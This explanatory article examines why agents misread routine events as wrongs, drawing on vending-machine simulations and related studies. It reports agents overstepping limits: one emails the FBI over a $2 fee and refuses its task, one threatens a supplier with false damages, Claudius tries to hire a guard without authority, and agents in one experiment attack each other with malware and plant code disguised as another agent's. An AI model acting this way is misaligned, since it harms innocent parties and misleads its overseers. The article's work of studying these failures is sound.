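# When failing AI agents mistake routine events for hostile acts

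## What does it mean for an AI agent to read a routine event as a wrong?

AI agents built on language models sometimes treat an ordinary event as a wrong that someone has done to them. One early case comes from a simulated vending-machine business, which the company Andon Labs built to test whether agents stay coherent over long, simple jobs. The simulation charged each agent a $2 daily operating fee. One agent concluded that its business was closed, then saw the fee taken anyway. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reproduces the email the agent addressed to the FBI, which reported this routine fee as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime".

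### How an agent learns what is going on

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An agent is an LLM that a program runs in a loop. The model reads its recent history, calls a tool, reads the result and continues. A tool is any function the program offers the model, such as sending an email or checking a bank balance. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

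Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a tool request. After a tool request, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model writes a final message. Codex sends the full prompt each time, so any information about earlier steps that the model is to use must be in that prompt.

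The text a model can see at one step is called its context window. It has a maximum length, which engineers measure in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) points out that tool results, user messages and the model's own reasoning all accumulate there. An agent therefore reads its own earlier statements alongside reports from outside. If it wrote forty steps ago that the shop had closed, that sentence may still be in the window, next to the sales figures.

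Designers handle a full context window in different ways. In most of the vending-machine runs, the agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. Codex instead replaces the conversation with a shorter version, a process called compaction. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. An expected delivery date could easily be one of those details.

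Agents can also save notes outside the context window and read them back. Backlund and Petersson gave theirs a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a database searchable by similarity of meaning. Notes help memory only if the agent rereads them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that earned the most in that test, wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day and never retrieved one, though writing the summaries may have helped it reason. All these tools are meant for state tracking, which means keeping a correct record of how things stand, such as which orders have arrived.

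The agents in these cases know their surroundings only through text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a general worry among philosophers about how a system whose only inputs are strings of text could understand anything about the external world. A working agent faces a narrower, more practical difficulty. In the vending-machine simulation, the agent could not look at its shelves and had to ask a second agent, which did the physical work of stocking the machine and collecting the cash. Each morning the first agent received a notice of what had sold and whether it had new email.

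An environment signal is anything an agent receives from its surroundings, such as a tool result, an error, an email, a charge or the lack of a reply. These signals often have more than one plausible explanation. A stock count of zero could mean that the supplier has kept the money or that the delivery van is still on the road. An unanswered email might mean a refusal or a public holiday. A shopkeeper could check the storeroom or telephone. An agent can make another tool call, but if the model doesn't generate one, the agent continues with whichever interpretation it already has.

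### The three parts of a grievance reading

In a grievance reading, an agent interprets an event as a wrong that someone has done to it or its task. The agent forms a belief about the situation, attributes wrongful intent to someone, and responds with a demand or sanction. In the fee case, the agent believed that its business had ended and that it owed nothing more. It attributed the charge to theft through a compromised system and called in the police.

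The scheme adapts a well-known one from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three steps by which an experience becomes a dispute. Naming is telling oneself that an experience has been harmful. Blaming is holding another person or organisation at fault for the harm. Claiming is voicing the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. Their example is a shipyard worker who stops taking his bad lungs for granted, holds his employer or the maker of the asbestos insulation responsible, and asks for compensation.

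The framework does not fit agents exactly. Felstiner and colleagues let the injured person decide what counts as an injury, but in a simulation anyone can check the log to see whether the goods arrived. Their idea of fault also includes carelessness, as when a supplier loses an order and owes a refund but has not committed fraud. The agents in the troubling cases tend to assume fraud straight away. This is called hostile attribution, which means taking an ambiguous or harmless act as intended to harm. Claiming is addressed to the party at fault, but an agent may instead write to the police or lock a colleague out of an account, so "demand or sanction" describes the last part better.

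They observe that a claim becomes a dispute when the other side rejects it, and that a delay counts as a rejection if the claimant interprets it as resistance. This applies unchanged to AI agents, and an agent waiting for an email has little to interpret besides the delay.

Felstiner and colleagues were mostly concerned about misses, where people fail to notice a wrong, as with the shipyard workers who expected to have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. The FBI email is a false alarm, where the agent saw a wrong that hadn't happened. An agent can make both errors, and correcting one may well cause the other.

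Each of the three parts of a grievance reading can be wrong while the other two are right, provided we judge the attribution and the demand by what would be reasonable if the belief were true. For example, an agent might check its storeroom a few hours too early, conclude that a supplier with a history of cheating has taken its payment and shipped nothing, and ask for a refund. The suspicion and the request would both have been fair if the facts had been as the agent believed, so its only error was thinking that the delivery had failed to arrive.

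Suppose a billing fault charges an agent twice for one order. The agent calls the supplier a thief and asks for the second payment back. It is right that it was charged twice and is due a refund, but it mistakes an error for theft.

Real cases are seldom so clear-cut. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, three agents had orders to move the same software from Python into three different languages, so they were bound to get in one another's way. All the models tested "quickly assumed that others were purposefully impeding their work", according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions*. The interference was real, but it came from the orders, so the agents misread one another's intent. They were also wrong to respond by attacking each other with malware.

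Language models are less likely than people to see malice when they judge a stranger in a story. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave the model Gemma 4 12B a story about an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers, and who either reports them or keeps quiet. They then had the model complete a sentence about why he acted that way. The model named a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues in 0 to 1 percent of answers, compared with 8.5 to 16.3 percent, depending on what the employee did, for human readers writing in their own words.

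When Wu and Shi added one sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model's figure rose to between 55 and 93 percent. A control sentence saying he had moved an armchair left it at 7 percent or less. The model was judging one short text as a bystander, so the result transfers only loosely to an agent guarding its own money over hundreds of steps. Still, when an agent reads an event as a wrong, the result is a reason to look for what in its context prompted that reading, including the large part the agent wrote itself.

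An agent can also make an unreasonable demand when it has good reason to think a wrong has occurred. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office managed by Claudius, a version of its Claude model. A staff member told Claudius that several people had been taking things from the fridge without paying. Claudius could not verify this, and some of the staff enjoyed playing tricks on it, but the report was plausible and shoplifting is clearly a wrong. Claudius first proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, though nobody knew who they were. It then tried to hire the staff member who had reported them as a security officer, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 hourly wage it offered was below California's minimum.

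Claudius backed down when a colleague objected. In worse cases, the agent keeps going and escalates, with each action more severe than the last or further outside the task.

### Four things that resemble it

Felstiner and colleagues distinguish a grievance from a complaint against no one in particular, such as one about the weather. Failing agents produce many complaints of this second kind, along with other text that an observer could mistake for a grievance.

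- A plain mistake with no culprit: a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent that had not understood how to stock its machine put the poor sales down to a bad location and began looking into permits for a new one.
- Despair with no culprit: a Gemini 1.5 Pro agent wrote that it was down to its last few dollars and "hoping for a miracle", with about half of its starting money still in the account.
- A justified complaint: an agent protests that a supplier has taken its money and sent nothing, and the supplier has done exactly that.
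- An accusation the agent knows to be false: agents in Anthropic's software experiment planted malicious code that they had disguised as another agent's.

An agent that makes a mistake or despairs isn't accusing anyone of a wrong, though it can ruin a business just as thoroughly. Nor does a factual error necessarily lead to an accusation. Backlund and Petersson found that their models usually went wrong at the same point, by assuming an order had arrived before it had, but then behaved quite differently from one another. One o3-mini agent looked for someone who could fix the problem. Later it began writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which did nothing, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

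A justified complaint may have exactly the same wording as one that mistakes a routine event for a wrong, so judging it requires knowing what actually happened. In the original simulation, one agent accused a supplier who had in fact sent the goods. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version with adversarial suppliers and failed deliveries, where the same email could be correct. Futurism reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did poorly in the new version, which Andon Labs attributed mostly to the model trusting its suppliers too much.

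To tell an honest misreading from a lie, an investigator needs the trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. If the trace shows an agent writing code and then attributing it to another agent, the agent had the correct information in its context. Many traces are less clear. For example, an email that would have corrected the agent's mistake may be in the context window, but that does not prove the model used it.

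### What "believes" and "blames" mean here

Words such as "believes" and "blames" usually describe people, and some researchers prefer to use them sparingly. Shanahan (2022) warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that terms such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. When applied to an agent, such words can be taken to describe what it writes and does. An agent believes that its business is closed if it states this as fact and acts accordingly, for instance by sending closure notices. It blames a supplier if it attributes a bad motive to the supplier in its messages and directs its demands there.

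Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, allows for this usage. He notes that people who work on AI already speak of a system's "models" and "goals", and that these terms are less controversial than "belief" and "desire" because hardly anyone thinks they require a mind. Even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. Chalmers also separates a proposition from the attitude a system takes to it, which is useful when reading a trace. An agent may suppose that "the supplier kept the money" and be about to check it, or it may have already accepted this and be acting on it. The proposition is part of a grievance reading only in the second case.

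None of this settles whether the agent feels wronged. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that almost all theories of belief allow a belief to occur without any accompanying experience, so even people who think agents have beliefs in the full sense can leave the question open. Emotional language in a trace is also weak evidence of feeling. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as anger and desperation and affect what the model does, including how often it resorts to blackmail in tests. The paper uses "functional emotions" for the resulting behaviour, in which the model writes and acts much as a person influenced by that emotion might.

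They add that none of this implies subjective experience. They also found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity, because the patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current stretch of text. An agent that sends a supplier a furious, threatening email in capital letters may have no anger that outlasts the email, and may be playing the part of a cheated shopkeeper, but the supplier still receives the threat.

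## How did a $2 fee become a crime and a delivery become fraud in the vending-machine simulation?

Andon Labs founders Backlund and Petersson published their vending-machine test in February 2025. Backlund later said in *Autonomous Organizations*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the company, that any adult could do the job. Yet two of the agents made wild accusations, one against unknown cybercriminals and the other against a supplier. In both cases the trouble began with an order that had not arrived yet.

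### How the simulation worked

Each agent started with $500. The simulation ended a run early if the agent could not pay its $2 daily fee for ten days in a row. Otherwise a run lasted 2,000 messages, which usually took five to ten hours and used about 25 million tokens. Each model had five runs with the 30,000-token memory. For comparison, one person with no preparation did the job for five hours through a chat window.

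To get stock, an agent searched the web for wholesalers and emailed them to ask what they sold. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the replies using real information about each company, and the agent received them the next day. The agent then emailed an order with the products and quantities, a delivery address and an account number for the wholesaler to charge. A few days later, the goods reached its storeroom and the agent received an email confirming this. It then had to tell its sub-agent, a second agent that did the physical work, to move the goods into the machine.

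The model that played the suppliers had no instructions to be difficult. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that it was essentially prompted to act as a supplier and answer emails accordingly. If an agent in this version suspected a supplier of cheating, it was therefore almost certainly wrong.

Each time the agent used a tool, the simulated clock moved forward by between five minutes and five hours, except for one tool that skipped to the next morning. If the agent replied without using a tool, the program sent it a fixed reminder to continue its mission. The agent had no tool for closing the business.

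The final score was the agent's net worth, which counted cash, money still in the machine and unsold stock at the wholesale price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 over its five runs, compared with $844.05 for the person. In its best run, it tracked how many units of each product were left and worked out that it sold more at weekends, which the person never noticed. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model from the same company, averaged $373.36 and sold only 23 items in a typical run.

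### The mistake about delivery dates

The agents' usual mistake was to assume too early that an order had arrived. The confirmation email gave an expected arrival date, and on the morning of that date the agent believed the goods were already in the storeroom, although they might not come until later in the day. It told the sub-agent to stock the machine, and the sub-agent reported an error because there was nothing to stock.

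Backlund and Petersson judge that a person could easily recover from this by waiting for the arrival email or checking the storeroom again later. They do not report whether the person in their comparison ran into the problem, but their judgement seems right. The agents could also have waited or checked again, since they had tools for reading email and listing what was in storage.

### From a late order to the FBI

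The run that led to the FBI email was the shortest of Sonnet's five, at about 18 simulated days. The agent assumed too early that its orders had arrived, so it failed to stock the machine. It also misremembered or had never understood the bankruptcy rule, and thought that ten days without a sale would end the business, when the real condition was ten days in a row of unpaid fees. With about $480 in the bank and a fee of $2 a day, the agent could have kept paying for 240 days, or about eight months, while it sorted out a late delivery.

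By message 190, the agent was searching the web for emergency contacts and a way to reach a chief executive. Three messages later it emailed an "Executive Team" about a critical system failure that threatened "immediate business collapse". It wrote that it had tried every technical and operational channel without a response. It had been looking for a vending-machine support team that did not exist. At message 245 it announced that the business was about to close, with less than 24 hours left.

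Up to this point, the published excerpts contain no accusation. The agent was writing in alarm to people who weren't there, but it was asking for help with a fault.

Then the agent noticed that the simulation had taken another $2. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the agent was trying to give up and save its remaining money, but that he and Backlund had built no way for it to do so. The agent had closed the business only by sending emails, so the daily fee was still due.

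At message 311, the agent wrote to "All Departments" about unauthorised fees. It stated as fact that the business had officially terminated on February 15, 2025, that all operations had ceased, that it had sent closure notices and that it had asked for its funds back. The agent had itself done or announced all of these things. The only new information from outside was the $2 charge.

At message 359 the agent wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It now described the $2 charge as theft through a "compromised vending machine system", though nothing in the excerpts suggests a break-in of any kind. The agent wrongly believed that the business had closed. Even if it had, the accusation and the report to the FBI would have been unreasonable, because a fee that continues after a closure usually means that somebody forgot to cancel it, and the sensible response is to ask for the money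 back.

Petersson said in *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, that they had not programmed a way for the FBI to respond, and that the agent became more extreme when it got no reply.

When the program sent its usual reminder to continue, the agent refused. It wrote that the business was dead, that it had surrendered all its assets to the FBI and that "only crimes are occurring". The money was still in its account. After a later reminder, it wrote what looked like an automated entry in a federal crime database. The entry cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and listed attempts to use the "surrendered tools" or continue the mission as potential crimes. The agent was now treating the reminders as an offence too, although the program was sending them because the agent wasn't using its tools.

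Later messages were no longer about crime. In one, the agent wrote a notice from the universe declaring that the business did not physically exist. In another, it described its own complete silence in square brackets. The last message, number 1,076, was blank. If reminders and replies alternated, the agent ignored or turned down about 300 more reminders after the one it answered with the bracketed description.

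The crime-database entry also listed $24 as "funds stolen" and $476 as still "under attack", which add up to the $500 the agent started with. The agent had sold nothing, and twelve daily fees of $2 come to $24. These totals suggest that it counted every fee since the business opened as stolen, including those it had paid as ordinary running costs while still trying to trade. The agent closed the business because it thought it was nearing ten days without a sale, which suggests that most of the twelve fees came before the closure.

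An 18-day run should have produced about eighteen fees, but the figures don't match that, and Backlund and Petersson do not explain the difference. They give Sonnet's lowest final net worth as $476, the same amount that the agent listed as under attack, which suggests that the simulation took no more fees after that entry. The clock moved when the agent used its tools, so the agent had probably stopped the charges by refusing to work, though the excerpts give no sign that it noticed.

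The story has changed a little in retelling. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* attributes the run to Claudius, the agent that later ran Anthropic's office shop. The article begins with ten days of no sales and leaves out the mistake about the delivery, so the fee seems unexplained. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests new models, told CBS News that the agent felt it was being scammed and had "a sense of moral responsibility". That description is generous, since the agent reported a crime without evidence. According to the same report, the emails were never sent.

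In the trace, the notices about unauthorised charges came before the FBI email, although Petersson gave the reverse order in his interview with Latent Space. The agent first complained about a charge and alleged a crime about fifty messages later, so the accusation grew in steps.

### From a late order to "total legal destruction"

Haiku bought $272.50 of goods from a vendor, Adrian Everett, who charged its account and shipped them. It checked its inventory once, before they arrived, and accused him of keeping the money and shipping nothing.

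The agent then emailed Everett every day, shortening its notice of legal action from 30 days to one second. In the subject line of one email, it demanded "complete financial restoration or total legal destruction". Supplier replies in the simulation arrived the next day at the earliest, so Everett could not have met the one-second deadline.

In the same email, the agent called his response "deliberately evasive", so he had evidently written back, but the excerpts do not include his reply. A supplier who had shipped the goods might well have answered that they had been delivered, and an agent convinced that they had not could easily take that for evasion.

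The demand came with a calculation. The agent wanted its $272.50 back, $154 for 77 days of fees at $2 a day, and at least $30,500 for the destruction of its business:

$272.50 + (77 × $2) + $30,500 = $30,926.50

Much later in the run, the agent claimed $54,520.50 in damages and referred to a 124-day timeline. The excerpt does not break down this total, but the same formula would produce it if the claim for destruction had risen to $54,000.

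| Part of the demand | At 77 days | At 124 days (inferred) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refund for the goods | $272.50 | $272.50 |
| Daily fees at $2 | $154.00 | $248.00 |
| Destruction of the business | $30,500.00 | $54,000.00 |
| Total | $30,926.50 | $54,520.50 |

On this reading, the agent's claim for destruction grew by $23,500 in 47 days, which is exactly $500 a day, the same amount as its starting capital.

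The agent's arithmetic is correct, but its account of events is false. Everett owed no refund, because the goods had arrived. The agent had to pay the daily fee whether or not it had anything to sell, and the money did not go to Everett. The $30,500 is 61 times what the business had at the start, and nothing in the excerpts supports it. Someone who only checked the agent's addition would find no mistake. They would have to check the storeroom to see that the goods had arrived.

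Haiku's request for a refund is the most reasonable part. If a supplier took $272.50 and sent nothing for 77 days, a customer would be right to ask for the money back and might fairly suspect fraud. Haiku was also right when it first checked, because the goods had not arrived yet. Its mistake was to rely on that one check for months. The simulation was designed to email agents when their goods were in storage, so Haiku's inbox probably contained a notice that the goods had arrived.

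The excerpts include two long sets of instructions from Haiku to its sub-agent. Haiku ordered a "nuclear" legal intervention, with a small-claims filing, a press release and a social media campaign to expose the vendor. In the later set, Haiku called the intervention "quantum nuclear". The sub-agent could do none of this, because its tools were for stocking the machine, collecting cash, setting prices and listing the machine's contents. Only the sub-agent could have put Everett's goods on sale, by stocking them in the machine.

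Backlund and Petersson print the one-second email twice, under two message numbers, so its exact place in the run is uncertain. The direction is clear enough from the shrinking deadlines and the growing total. By the end, the daily fee had used up the agent's money.

### The same mistake without an accusation

The o3-mini agent that looked for help and the Gemini 1.5 Pro agent that despaired had both made much the same mistake about a delivery. Neither accused anyone, even though the Gemini agent thought nearly all its money was gone.

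Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the repeated reminder to continue might be one reason agents fail, because it creates "some kind of weird dynamic". That may be true of failure in general, but the reminder can't be enough to produce an accusation like the one in the FBI case. While o3-mini was writing out its tool calls as ordinary sentences, it received the same reminder repeatedly, and in the published part of its trace it calmly announces the next day each time.

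Petersson also said that the Anthropic models in the test were all very emotional, with Haiku worse than Sonnet, while the Gemini models "just kind of got depressed". The published traces fit this impression, but it comes from only a few runs, and the same model could behave differently from run to run. For example, the Sonnet agent that blamed its poor sales on the location accused nobody, though it wasted time trying to get a tax number for a new site and arranging meetings with vendors about other business models.

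Gemini 2.0 Flash is the most interesting comparison because it recovered. At message 245, it said that its business had failed and it could not continue. More than 700 messages later, it was begging for something to do and offering to search for cat videos or write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. It asked whether it was trapped in a digital prison. Then it began to write about itself in the third person, as a character in a story.

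In the story, the agent listlessly checks its inbox, expecting another shipping notification for products it cannot reach. At message 1,081 it rereads an email and notices for the first time that it was sent after the attempt to stock the machine. So the attempt had failed because the goods had not yet arrived, and they might be there now. The agent asked its sub-agent to restock, which worked, and it went on to make some sales.

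Flash recovered without any new information, by comparing the date in the email it already had with the time of its own failed attempt. The same comparison would have undermined Haiku's case against Everett, assuming Haiku had also received an arrival email. Flash's switch to storytelling may have helped, since a narrator can describe a character's mistake from the outside, but a single run isn't enough to tell.

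It probably helped that Flash had despaired rather than accused anyone, because an agent that thinks its business has failed has no particular reason to distrust a shipping email. If it thought the supplier was a fraud, it might take the same email as another lie. Nobody has tested this on these models.

A more recent agent dealt with a similar problem by waiting. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put each agent in charge of twenty vending machines and a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. On day 170 of one run, an agent using the model Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites while an order was still in transit. The simulator rejected all 49 of its instructions because the warehouse did not have enough of the requested products. The agent ended its day and waited for the delivery.

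A sensible shopkeeper would have done the same in 2025. But Shi and colleagues warn that their examples do not show how common a behaviour is. Their agents also had an easier job in one respect, because they received a daily report that included stock in transit, while the agents in the original test had to track their orders themselves.

### What nobody counted

Backlund and Petersson measured net worth, sales, tool use and how long agents kept selling, but did not count accusations. They reproduced short excerpts from a handful of runs, and chose Haiku's as the clearest and most worrying example of an agent going off on a tangent. They mention that several other runs also went off course, but don't say how many of those agents blamed someone. The main comparison had 45 runs if each of the nine models ran five times, but Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and lowest scores are identical, which suggests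 that it ran only once. The two published accusations, out of about 40 runs, are therefore a minimum and can't be used as a rate.

The excerpts also have gaps. In the Sonnet run, nearly fifty messages separate the complaint about unauthorised fees from the email to the FBI, and none of them are printed. Whatever led the agent to treat a charge as a crime probably happened during those messages, perhaps a failed search, another fee, an unanswered email, or the agent rereading what it had written.

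Backlund and Petersson came close to testing whether the fee itself mattered when they ran GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with a daily fee of $0, $2 or $5. Removing the fee did not raise sales, because the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. At $5, every run ended before day 100. But they compared only the number of items sold, and GPT-4o mini was not one of the models whose accusations they published. Removing the fee from Sonnet's runs would have been more informative, because it would have shown whether an agent that had "closed" its business found something else to report.

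Later work has not filled this gap. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) found unsafe behaviour in 64.9 percent of runs in which agents encountered ordinary errors such as missing files, but none of its 13 categories covers accusing someone.

Repeating the original runs would now be difficult. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 28, 2025 and Claude 3.5 Haiku on February 19, 2026, and requests to retired models fail. Anthropic has promised to preserve the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and hopes to make past models public again at some point. For now, outside researchers can run the simulation on newer models, but they can't easily find out how often these two would have called the FBI or threatened a supplier.

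## How does a small mistake about timing turn into a lasting false belief?

In the vending-machine runs that ended in accusations, the agents misjudged when a delivery would come and never corrected the mistake. It seems to harden in four steps:

1. The supplier's email gives an expected date, and the agent treats it as the date on which the goods are there.
2. On that morning the agent finds nothing in stock and takes this as confirmation that the delivery has failed.
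3. It does not look again.
4. It writes emails and notes about the failure. These stay in its context window, and it later reads them as evidence.

Backlund and Petersson report that their agents usually went wrong through the first two steps, and they report the third for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The fourth is an inference from the traces. It fits the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent well, which listed its own closure notices among its reasons for calling the $2 fee unauthorised.

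### How an expected date becomes a fact

"Expected on the 9th" and "here on the 9th" differ by one word. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested how much such small differences matter, using mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that rewrite conversations as short stored facts. In the test conversations, someone mentioned early on that Alice had become an administrator, but by the end she could only view files. An agent then used the stored facts to decide what she was allowed to do.

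When the conversation included a correction, mem0 and LangMem both stored it, and the agent granted nothing it shouldn't have. When her status had changed outside the conversation, both kept a flat statement about her promotion, with no sign that it might be out of date. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

Kwon also put the false claim directly in the prompt, worded in different ways. When the prompt stated flatly that Alice was an administrator, all five models wrongly granted 81 percent of requests. When it said she was "probably" one, two Claude models granted none and the other three models granted 24 to 40 percent. Kwon did not test delivery dates, but an agent that drops the word "expected" from its notes could well mislead itself in the same way.

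Agents are also poor at judging when to check something again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations that included tool calls. The models often failed to account for the time that had passed between messages, so they relied on old results or repeated checks unnecessarily. Haiku, which checked its storeroom only once, is an extreme case of relying on old results.

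### How an agent should update its belief

Researchers often describe an agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent never directly sees the true state of the world, such as what is in the storeroom, so it uses observations to maintain a belief about that state. At each step, it should update this belief based on what it has just done and observed.

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing Isn't Believing* that many agents based on language models never write this belief down, so the model has to work it out again from the whole history.

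Bayes' rule gives the correct update. Let F mean that the order has failed, and let o be a new observation:

odds of F after o = odds of F before o × P(o if F) / P(o if not F)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the observation is equally likely whether or not the order has failed, the ratio is 1 and the belief should not change.

An agent's own message has a ratio of 1. The model wrote it from the history it already had, without checking the storeroom again, so it would have written the same thing whether or not the van was on its way. However often the agent rereads the message, its confidence should not change. A note such as "storeroom empty at 8 a.m. on the 9th" is still useful if the original tool result has dropped out of the context window, but the agent should count it only once, in place of that result, and keep the time attached.

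Suppose that 2 percent of orders fail. The van usually comes in the afternoon, so even if the order is on track, there is a 90 percent chance that the storeroom is empty at 8 a.m. on the due date. If the order has failed, the storeroom is certainly empty. An empty storeroom is therefore only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, times as likely when the order has failed as when it hasn't. Finding it empty raises the chance of failure from 2 percent to only 2.2 percent, so the early check provides almost no evidence.

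Now suppose the agent believes the goods should be there by 8 a.m. and sees only a 2 percent chance that the storeroom would be empty if all were well. The ratio becomes 1 / 0.02, or 50, and its estimate of the chance of failure rises to 51 percent. On each of the next two mornings, the agent rereads its own complaint instead of checking. It treats the complaint as an independent report that is five times as likely if the order has failed as if it has not.

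| Date | What happens | Correct record | Chance of failure | Faulty record | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| 9th | Storeroom empty at 8 a.m.; van comes at 3 p.m. | "Due today, not here yet. Check again tonight." | 2.2% | "Due today and not here. Delivery failed." | 51% |
| 10th | Goods in storeroom; arrival email in inbox | "40 cans in the storeroom. Stock the machine." | 0% | "Delivery failed, as I told the supplier yesterday." | 84% |
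| 11th | No new delivery | "Machine stocked. Six cans sold." | 0% | "Delivery failed, as I have now reported twice." | 96% |

The numbers are invented, but they show two separate errors. The agent first misread the date, which only brought it to about even odds, and a quick check of the storeroom would have shown whether it was right. It then counted its own complaints as evidence. This made it 96 percent sure without any new information, so it would also see less reason to check.

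The check at 8 a.m. on the 9th should have returned "unknown", but it could only return success or failure. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes checks that return true, false or unknown, because a change may take time to become visible.

Even a correct observation becomes less reliable with time. *ERRAND* (2026) proposes a memory in which every stored fact has a probability of being out of date. If a fact stops being true at rate λ and becomes true again at rate μ, the standard formula for that probability, t days after a check, is:

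q(t) = λ / (λ + μ) × (1 − e^−(λ + μ)t)

Suppose an agent notes that "the storeroom is empty" when a delivery is due. Deliveries arrive at a rate λ of 1 per day, and stock lasts about ten days, so μ is 0.1 per day. The note then has a 61 percent chance of being wrong after one day and about a 91 percent chance after a week. In *ERRAND*, only evidence about the world can change the agent's belief, and the agent gets it either by deliberately checking or by coming across it during other work.

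### Announcing an action does not make it happen

Agents can make a similar mistake about their own actions, as the Sonnet agent did when it believed its closure notices had closed the business.

*AgentEval* (2026) states the general point that "A requested action is not a committed effect." In one of its test runs, an agent acting for one user named a different user in a permission request. The simulated system refused the request, and its state did not change. Anyone who counted the request as a change would have misdescribed the run, and an agent that reads only its own side of the exchange could make the same mistake.

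Sometimes the evidence against a false belief is visible to the agent. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a web agent that gave its final answer while the page still showed a pending status.

An agent's reports of its own success may contain no information. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent repeatedly made changes meant to raise conversion (usually the share of visitors who buy something). It claimed in all 54 cycles that its change would help, but the measured effect was zero or negative in 56 percent of them. The agent made the claim whether or not the change worked, so the likelihood ratio was 1, as it was for the complaints in the delivery example.

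Wang and colleagues studied when such a belief forms. They collected 100 cases in which an agent ignored something it had just observed in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For example, an agent might see a knife on a countertop but keep searching for one. They asked the model a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact at three points, and compared how strongly it leaned towards each answer with and without the history.

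The agents had no strong view before acting, but they formed a strong and mistaken one after acting, before they saw the result. Seeing the result moved them slightly toward the correct view, but on average they remained wrong. When the researchers added a description of the true state, the agents' beliefs became correct and they completed more tasks.

All 100 cases in the experiment were ones where the agent had ignored an observation, so they can't show how often this happens. But the agents had already settled on an outcome by the time the evidence came in, which suggests that the problem starts early.

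### Does the memory simply fill up?

A simpler explanation is that the agents had too much text to keep track of. Models often become less accurate as their input gets longer, and the email with the delivery date may have dropped out of a full context window.

Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model stopped selling with the average day on which its 30,000-token memory became full.

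| Model | Sales stop (day) | Memory full (day) | Difference (days) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |

Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input length could not be the whole explanation.

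The conclusion is probably right, but the correlation is weak support for it. The correlation depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which seems to have had only one run. Across the other eight models, it rises to 0.81. Even that wouldn't show that a full memory causes failure, because an agent that writes little each day takes longer to fill its memory and also gets more days out of its 2,000 messages, so both the full memory and the failure would tend to come later.

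Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context window filled, then stopped. The input stops growing once the window is full, so growing length can't explain why Sonnet stopped when it did. Forgetting might, because the agent was losing old messages throughout those 51 days, and seven of the nine models stopped selling after their windows had filled. But Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled, when on average it had not yet lost any messages. The Sonnet run that led to the FBI email lasted only about 18 days, so the supplier's email was probably still in the window when the agent misjudged the delivery.

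Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with larger memories did worse, though they should have done better if forgetting were the main problem. This is only modest evidence, because the test used one small model with five runs per setting and the results varied a lot. Larger memories may have hurt because they kept more of an agent's own mistakes in its input, or because models handle long inputs badly in general.

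### Experiments on errors that persist

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated these two explanations. They gave models a dictionary that assigned each word a number between −99 and 99, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding them when tested on each task separately. But on the combined task, even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

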